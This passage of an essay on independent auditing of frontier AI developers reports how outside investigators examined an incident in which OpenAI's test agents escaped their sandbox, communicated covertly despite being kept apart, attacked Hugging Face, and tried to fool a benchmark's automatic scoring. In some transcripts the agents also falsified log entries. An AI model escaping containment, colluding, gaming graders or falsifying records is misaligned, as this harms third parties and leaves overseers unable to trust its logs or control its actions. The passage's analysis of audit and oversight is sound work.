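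The most useful term may be Transluce's right to report refusals. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. In Dye's model, outsiders can't tell why a company is silent, but a list of refused requests shows them what the company chose to withhold. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see the findings that aren't made public.

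### What an outside inquiry added after the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published a separate one the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

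The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators also found that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Media accounts had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark, as Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and readers could naturally have assumed that the agents were after the answers. Locking up the answer key more securely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

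OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded its investigation process, its plans to prevent a repeat and a later intrusion into its own systems. It allowed METR to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

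The records also had gaps. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and called these agents "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agents under investigation had falsified entries, though only on a small scale. An outside auditor of an AI system therefore has to check whether the logs are accurate, which was much less of a concern with crash reports.

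OpenAI responded well to one complaint. It first invited the investigators for two days. After they asked how it had put together the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Without those return visits, METR could have published an analysis of whatever data OpenAI had selected.

OpenAI's report covered important matters outside METR's scope. According to Forlini, OpenAI admitted that it had not known about the attack until a week later and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report also lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. But the company left out the instructions it had given the agents and did not answer a request for comment about them.

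Hugging Face supplied a third account. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, and published a technical analysis on 29 July with code and evidence from its own systems. This was the only account based on records that OpenAI did not control. In that way it resembled the police and federal crash reports that outsiders use to check Waymo. Such records exist only when a model harms someone outside the company. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the attack.

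### Proposals for making private evaluations checkable

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes grading audits by how much assurance they give. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such labels would help readers, because "independently evaluated" is now used for very different kinds of work. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic should not be described in the same way as a few days with a finished model. The AI Evaluator Forum has also written AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to report the terms of its work.

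A grade for access doesn't measure the auditor's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", pointing to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss the Federal Reserve's examiners. This difference weakens the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors.

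METR's record counts against the harshest version of this criticism. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold without disclosing it. It takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. But it still depends on companies to invite it back, which creates a conflict of interest. In its report on the July break-in, METR admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

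Government testers could be given the power to demand access instead of asking for it. The European Commission already has this power, and the SAFE AI Act would grant it in the United States. Testers would also need staff who can draw out a model's abilities as well as the developer can. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in the newsletter Transformer in April 2026, gives a bleak account of the current arrangements. A weak government test could do harm because a developer could cite a pass as official proof of safety.

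Another approach is to let approved researchers study raw results in a secure room without taking copies away. Transluce will work partly in this way, on devices that OpenAI provides at its offices. A developer could make this arrangement more reliable by committing to its tests in advance and publishing a digital fingerprint of the complete results, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Researchers could then confirm that they were seeing every result, not just the best ones. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second team needs to be able to run the same test to find mistakes in the first team's work.

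Stronger penalties for false statements would also help, but mostly against outright lies. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably not false, because Anthropic's central estimate was below two. Readers would have learned much more from a rule requiring developers to publish their estimate with its range, for example "about 1.9, and possibly above 2", than from a larger fine.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

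Anthropic's main reply is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them share their reasoned conclusions. The security concern is real, because a full description of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous no matter who had it. Evaluators can also be attacked. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

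Security doesn't explain all the redactions. Anthropic told METR it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it may protect the public as well as Anthropic's business, if faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. But the evidence in question concerned how quickly Anthropic itself was accelerating, which is what the public most needed to know. A regulator could hold the unredacted report under a duty of confidentiality and rule on disputed passages, instead of leaving the final decision to the company under review.

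OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because criminals could exploit them before they are fixed. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a developer's safety claim was wrong, since the claim may be the only thing to correct. A fixed maximum delay would stop a company from holding back a report until the model is out of date.

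The cost of evaluation seems modest so far. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Its inquiry into the July break-in used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly because the transcripts were enormous. The developer may spend more on staff time, because its engineers have to prepare data and answer questions. Anthropic said an early collaboration with METR required significant support from its staff. Large developers can afford this. Evaluators may find it harder to keep up, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and now reviews several of the world's richest AI companies at once.
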